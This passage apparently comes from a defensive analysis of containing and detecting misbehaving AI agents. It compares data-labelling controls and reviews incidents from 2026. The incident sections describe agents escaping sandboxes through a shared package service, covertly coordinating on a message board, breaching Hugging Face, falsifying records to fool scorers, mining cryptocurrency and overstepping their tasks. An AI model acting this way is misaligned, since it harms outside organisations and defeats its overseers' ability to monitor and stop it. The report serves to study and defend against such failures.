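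An agent can also have a low attack rate because it hardly does anything. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. Some of these failures occurred because the underlying model did not reliably write a program that CaMeL could run.

Newer systems reduce task completion less. *Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules where the agent's actions reach the outside system. On AgentDyn without attacks, an agent using it completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. With attacks, the figures were 37.1% and 55.5%.

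### Following data through shell commands

FIDES and CaMeL check tool calls, but a coding agent's most important tool is the shell, where one command can start a script that reads several files and uploads them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system, works out which data could have moved where, and checks the result against its rules. It then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests, or discards both.

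In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command. Tether blocks the second upload because the report has inherited the inventory's label. A detector that examined only the command would treat both uploads alike.

On two benchmarks of coding and system administration, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews each command, stopped 92% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's rules in writing, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but missed more attacks.

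Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it could trace every action. The researchers excluded runs that used background programs or databases, as well as attacks that break no rule about data, such as malicious changes to code the agent may edit. They also refined the rules on benchmark runs, so the measured false-alarm rate of 4.7% is probably too low. Even at that rate, Tether would interrupt about 2,300 harmless sessions a day in the earlier example of a company with 50,000 daily sessions.

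*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks labels in the operating system, so a company doesn't have to rebuild its agents. In the paper's test, ActPlane got the agent to correct 86 of 114 rule violations, compared with 41 for a version of FIDES that checked only tool calls. The difference came mostly from violations hidden inside scripts. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 runs that followed the rules. It slowed agent work by 1.9% and compiling the Linux kernel, a more demanding job, by up to 8.4%.

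### Case B with labels

Suppose the company allows three readers for the configuration file: the developer, the build server and the company's own account with the model provider. It treats package documentation as untrusted. An agent with simple label tracking would then go through these steps:

1. The developer asks for a repair. The model's input is trusted.
2. The agent reads the documentation. The input is now untrusted.
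3. The agent opens the configuration file. Anything the model writes from now on may go only to the three readers.
4. The model proposes an upload with the stranger's key. The instruction rule blocks it because untrusted text contributed to the decision. The data rule blocks it because the stranger's account is not a permitted reader.

The data rule works only if the system can identify the account behind the key. If it can identify only the provider's domain, it allows the upload for the same reason a firewall does. The instruction rule doesn't have this problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible message containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from.

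However, the instruction rule would often block case A too. To repair a build, an agent usually has to read text written by outsiders, such as documentation or another project's error messages. After that, the rule would reject even the upload the developer asked for. FIDES or CaMeL could have a model without tools extract a single setting from the documentation, but the agent may not know which setting it needs until it has read the text. Such designs do worst on this kind of task.

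ActPlane, which applies labels in the operating system, labels the agent's whole process if that process opens the password file. A strict data rule would then cut the agent off from its model, so the company would have to exempt the model's provider, which would let case B through again. Tether examines the commands that an agent proposes, not the agent's own calls to its model. A company could therefore forbid commands from sending secrets to the provider without stopping the agent. But it could not also allow uploads to its own account there, because Tether's network rules distinguish hosts, not accounts.

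### When labels spread too far

The false alarm in case A is an example of *label creep*, in which strict labels spread until they restrict much of an agent's harmless work. In Tether's tests, 17 of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a text search across every folder. The search opened secret files, so Tether treated the agent as having read them.

Dividing the work among several agents reduces label creep, because each agent has its own label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated such teams without a language model. Fewer tool calls acquired a sensitive label when there were more agents, and when a few of them handled all the sensitive tools. But larger teams can have many more connections to monitor, and even the best arrangement left some label creep. The researchers conclude that agents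 also need *declassification*, a controlled way of removing labels. FIDES's yes-or-no answers can do this, since one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

Finer labels would also help, but a language model's output doesn't show which parts of its input it used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% to 14% of the inputs that real programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Its tool estimates which inputs mattered from the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much the model draws on each part of the text. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, the tool removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

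The 1% figure is an average that holds only if new prompts resemble the ones used to calibrate the tool, and an attacker has good reason to write text that doesn't. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Using one label for a whole session is safe but makes an interactive agent impractical, while labeling each item is more usable but can be too weak if an attacker deliberately obscures where the item came from.

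A company also has to label its data and tools. CaMeL writes its program before it receives any results, so it must already know the format of every tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls adding this information a modest, one-time job. Writing policies for every kind of task is more work. *APPA* (2026) lets a company add labels gradually and keep using tools that don't have them yet.

### Overreach without a planted instruction

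In case C, the agent may have read only trusted text, which leaves the instruction rule nothing to detect. Such failures are common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and identified 14 kinds of trigger, only two of which were malicious. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a test in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1% without that statement.

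The data rule still catches case C, whether the idea came from a stranger, the developer or the agent itself, because the public is not a permitted reader of the configuration file. The table compares the rules, assuming someone has labelled the file correctly.

| Rule | A: build server, as asked | B: approved provider, stranger's account | C: public paste site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS profile that lists the build server and the provider | Allowed | Probably allowed | Detected, perhaps too late |
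| No uploads after reading untrusted text | Blocked if the agent read any | Blocked | Blocked only if the agent read any |
| Secret file may go only to approved hosts | Allowed | Allowed if the provider is approved for secrets | Blocked |
| Secret file may go only to approved accounts | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the last rule gives the right answer in all three cases. In case C, though, a cautious system labels everything the agent writes as secret once the agent has opened the configuration file, so it would also block a harmless error message posted to get help. If the password instead reaches the agent through the error messages, the rule works only when the label follows the password from the file, through the build program, to its output. Tether is designed to track such flows, but a system that labels only the results of tool calls could miss this one.

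Data rules don't catch an agent that oversteps its task but shares data only with permitted readers. The agent in Anthropic's log that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster would pass these rules if the cluster was allowed to hold such tokens. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that phones an airport without being asked and another that reads a user's bank activity to plan a travel budget. Such excessive access to information may be common. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models and found that agents widely accessed more information than the request required, especially when the request was vague.

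Recognising these cases takes judgement, because the action has to be compared with the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a model as the judge and instructs it to excuse an action if it was strictly necessary or if the agent asked first. A label can record that a token went to an internal cluster, but the judge has to decide whether the repair required sending it there.

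## What was noticed, and when, in known incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. People and security tools noticed the agents several times before the break-in, but nobody stopped them for good. This is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking another company. Published accounts of it and a few other cases show what revealed the agents, how people interpreted the signs, and how long it took to work out whose agents were responsible.

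Most of these agents were in training or in hacking tests, so the cases are indirect evidence about sanctioned agents in ordinary companies. But the main difficulty is similar, because OpenAI had approved the agents, ran them on its own machines and gave them a service to use, and they misbehaved through that service.

### An approved package service and one shared credential

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the tests, in which agents had to attack programs with known flaws as part of a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents ran in isolated containers with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model trained to be persistent carried out most of the later attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

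The agents still needed software packages. OpenAI supplied them through its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a service that can fetch packages from the internet and store copies. Many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

This design probably made misbehaviour harder to trace. When an agent tricked the package service into fetching something external, the connection came from the service, which exists to make such connections. The service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that had none. Because many workloads shared a credential, the account name on a request could not identify the agent that sent it.

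Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. The agents could also communicate through this component by leaving entries for others to read.

### What OpenAI noticed from May to early July

On 8 May, a training task directed an agent to files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The shared credential already allowed the agents to write files, so they didn't need a security flaw to build it.

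By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what happened next.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, so it continued.

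OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Plausibly, the responders weren't alarmed by a port sweep from a hacking evaluation because such an evaluation is supposed to produce hacking. If so, they were reassured when they traced the alert to an approved test, but they should have asked whether the agents were staying inside that test.

The agents used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July, which triggered the next alert from OpenAI's monitoring on 5 July. While investigating, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

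This was a much stronger response than the one on 27 June, but responders treated the problem as a compromised service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Other staff had identified the board eight days before the outage alert.

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board through a route that needed no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Withdrawing the shared credential had therefore not closed off the service.

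### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access keys exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used exposed keys and flaws in Hugging Face's data processing to get into its production systems. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking benchmarks.

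OpenAI's account mentions no alert from its own tools between the restart of the tests and 19 July. This may be partly because the agents did much of their work from outside OpenAI's network. They had taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, and they sent commands to Hugging Face from there.

Hugging Face noticed the compromise within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found it by correlating signals from a language model that sorts through security records. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their access and about 58 hours after they first extracted internal data.

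The disclosure makes the detection look smoother than it was. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller forensic account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of it, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. This is compatible with the disclosure if the correlation that exposed the intruders came late. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

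Hugging Face's detection is the best real example of the approach that worked in Canale's simulation, where combining weak signals found attacks that individual alerts missed. It doesn't show how well the approach works in general, because Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its system raises in a normal week. Hugging Face's task was also easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because the agents were intruders with stolen keys and had no legitimate reason to be on its machines.

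Elastic claims that its existing rules cover several stages of the attack. It argues for rules about outcomes, such as access to stored credentials or connections to unusual destinations, rather than trusting everything an agent's process starts. This is good advice and supports the case against broad exemptions for agents. But matching rules to an attack afterwards shows only that they might have fired at the time. Hugging Face's own tools did produce signals, and the difficulty was getting someone to act on them.

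Reconstructing the attack took a lot of work. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions, using logs it retrieved from the agents' outside base while stopping the attack. The agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the encoding.

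Investigators first tried commercial language models for this analysis, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

### How two investigations turned out to be one

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know who ran the agents or which model they used. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, and Willison dates it to 16 July.

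OpenAI's next security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service's identities and permissions. The requests came from later activity on OpenAI's own systems. This activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and some of it came from agents running on a different unreleased model.

Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 entries from a store of company secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but the theft shows why a slow response is risky even after a successful detection.

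On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside storage account that the agents used. They contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them, and learned that it had already replaced two after its own breach. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. Nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

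Hugging Face had evidence of the harm but couldn't identify the operator. OpenAI could identify its agents but didn't know what they had done elsewhere. A provenance tag might not have helped, because the agents used other people's keys and sent traffic through machines that OpenAI did not control. The same stolen credentials turned up in both investigations, so they served as an accidental tag.

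The reported date on which OpenAI first noticed the problem also changed as more information came out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cited a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The Decoder put the gap between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. A month later, OpenAI's technical report dated the earliest sighting by staff to about 26 May, eight weeks before the match with Hugging Face. Detection times in early press reports may therefore be unreliable.

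### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

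The message board occupied one area of the package service's storage, which held about 20 million entries by 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Judging by an initial sample, fewer than 5% of the rest looked like the result of ordinary package requests. Anyone who had opened this area and read a few dozen entries would have had good reason to investigate. But training a behavioural baseline on it after the rebuild would have meant using data that was mostly misbehaviour.

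The agents' written reasoning was often explicit too. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

The reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were classified as mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. Still, Hugging Face appears to have got the agents' main purpose wrong despite having a detailed record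 of their actions.

Some of the records were unreliable because agents looked for ways to falsify them, so that the scorer would believe they had solved their tasks properly. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests, though they could have missed subtler alterations. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. Either way, they are a good reason to record an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot access.

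*The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, although three considered it.

The independent researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they caught it making mistakes. They also agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or its response. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of when staff noticed and why they acted as they did. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but its report does not include their assessment.

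### Would reasoning monitors have caught the agents earlier?

After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and put each workload in its own small virtual machine. It is also adding host sensors, account and network traffic monitoring, and decoy resources that raise an alert when an agent touches them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

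The most important change for detection is wider use of chain-of-thought monitors, which check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data exfiltration and attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it comes from the company whose monitoring failed. OpenAI developed the current system after studying the incident, and it does not describe the test behind the claim or give a false-alarm rate.

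Paging someone a day before the breach would also have helped only if they had acted on it. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach and responders correctly traced it, but the evaluation continued on 27 June because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI's new rule could matter more than the monitor, because paged staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

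How disruptive this rule is depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of a company with 50,000 agent sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 false pages. At half an hour each, these would take 25 hours of staff time a day, and any that staff could not dismiss would interrupt legitimate work.

An ordinary company may also be unable to copy this approach. OpenAI can see its models' full reasoning, but a company that buys an agent may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

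*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, criticises OpenAI's report for lacking self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. The criticism is fair on detection. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. But without knowing why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, it is hard to judge whether the new rules would have changed their decision.

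### ROME and the cloud firewall

A firewall did better in an earlier case. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, introduced ROME, a model trained to work as an agent. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

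The team first treated this as a conventional security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. They compared the firewall alert times with their system records and the agent's training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the agent's logs contained the actions that had caused it.

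The agent had opened a connection that let an outside machine reach the server, and had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. The researchers do not date the alerts, so it is unclear how long they took to identify the agent.

The firewall could flag cryptocurrency mining more easily on a training server than it could have on a developer's laptop, because a training server is used for a narrow set of tasks that doesn't include mining. In case B of the failing build, the firewall would have no comparable violation to flag.

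Matching times also works better on some machines than on others. Suppose that an agent runs code during a fraction *q* of the time, and that *k* alerts occur at independent moments for some unrelated reason. The chance that all of them coincide with the agent's activity is

*q*^*k*.

If ten alerts are unrelated to an agent that is active 30% of the time, the chance that all ten occur while it is active is about 6 in a million. If the agent is active 90% of the time, the chance is about 35%, so the match proves little. Alibaba's researchers could also confirm the match in the agent's logs, but a company that doesn't keep such logs could not.

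### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

It is much less clear how the other cases came to light. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

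These are the dates when Anthropic told the public, not when it noticed the incidents. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to search old records, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this.

The tests illustrate a difficulty for monitors that compare an agent's actions with its instructions. The models attacked as instructed, and the main problem was that the target was real. A monitor with the same mistaken description of the test as the models could miss that. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It did find that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so their records may well have contained a warning.

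In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The two dates don't show how much of the roughly three-month delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach and how much came after. If most of it came after, better detection tools would have done little to shorten the delay.

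### The incidents compared

The table treats each of OpenAI's warnings separately because they came from different sources and led to different responses.

| Incident | Signal and who or what raised it | Response | When the responsible agent became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 26 May | Message board and disallowed internet access, observed by an internal team | None described | Immediately |
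| OpenAI, 27 June | Port sweep, flagged by a security monitoring tool | Staff let the evaluation continue | During the initial investigation |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Outage of the package service, flagged by monitoring | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later | Apparently the same day |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Unusual identity requests, flagged by a security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the evaluation after five and a half hours | The same day, with the link to Hugging Face a day later |
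| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Several security signals, correlated with the help of a language model | Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July | 20 July |
| ROME, reported in December 2025 | Network violations, flagged by a cloud firewall | Staff first suspected a configuration error or an intruder | After repeated alerts, at an unstated date |
| Anthropic's four tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed the cases and assessed the models' behaviour | Unclear |
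| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | The government was informed in September | Unclear |

In these incidents, a monitoring tool, an outage alert, a firewall and a set of correlated security records each exposed misbehaving agents. None of these detections required a new type of sensor designed for agents, although Hugging Face used a language model to interpret its records.

Attribution was faster when one organisation had both the alert and the agent's logs than when the evidence was divided between companies. OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep to an evaluation during their first investigation. Hugging Face had far more evidence of harm but could not identify the operator for a week after stopping the attack.

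### Failures to see and failures to act

A defender can fail to notice misbehaviour, or notice it and fail to act. Better sensors and logs help with the first problem, while the second requires clear rules about who may stop an agent and when.

OpenAI failed both to detect misbehavior and to act on what it had detected. From 8 to 18 July, agents used their internet access to attack another company without triggering any alert that OpenAI has reported. On 27 June, OpenAI failed to act even though responders had identified the evaluation, the message board and the route through the network. It also failed to act on the sighting in May, unless the team that made it had no way of telling the people who could have intervened.

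In the outage incident, staff recognised that the service was compromised and acted decisively on that, but they allowed the same kind of agents back onto the rebuilt service. At Hugging Face, the tools recorded the attack as it happened, and the delay came from combining and prioritising the signals.

A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let *s* be the chance that misbehaviour produces a signal, *r* the chance that staff recognise the signal for what it is, and *a* the chance that they then stop the agent. The chance of stopping the agent is

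*s* × *r* × *a*.

If *s* is 90% and the other two are 50%, the result is about 23%. Improving the sensors until *s* is 99% raises the result only to about 25%, whereas raising *a* to 90% instead raises it to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but a company in OpenAI's position on 27 June would have gained little from another sensor.

OpenAI presents the Hugging Face incident as a critical shift in what autonomous agents can do, while Horatau presents it as an operational failure of a familiar kind. OpenAI has a strong argument about prevention, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and went from controlling one machine to administering several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The record on detection favours Horatau. Security teams were looking for port sweeps and unauthorised administrator accounts long before language models existed, and on 20 July OpenAI's responders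 removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

The on-call staff knew enough to justify pausing the test. Besides the port sweep, they knew that agents were using a package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. It would still be unfair to judge the staff only by what happened later, because they may have handled many alerts from hacking evaluations that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how many.

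### Incidents that nobody has found

Like Intezer's count of alerts, the table leaves out anything that nobody noticed. It also leaves out incidents that nobody traced to an agent or made public, so it is a poor guide to the total number of incidents. Ten known incidents would imply 20 in total if defenders find and disclose half of them, but 1,000 if they find and disclose 1%.

When OpenAI searched its old training records after the attack, it found that it had missed agents occasionally using improvised communication channels during the training of several models. It found these cases only because a later, much noisier incident gave it a reason to look. It could also search complete records of what the agents had written and done, which few ordinary companies keep.

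In every case whose discovery is documented, the agents also did something conspicuous: they scanned networks, overloaded a service, mined cryptocurrency or took over other people's machines. A quiet leak like the small upload in case B would involve none of this. No incident in the table was discovered from a signal that faint, but we would expect that whether such leaks are rare or common.
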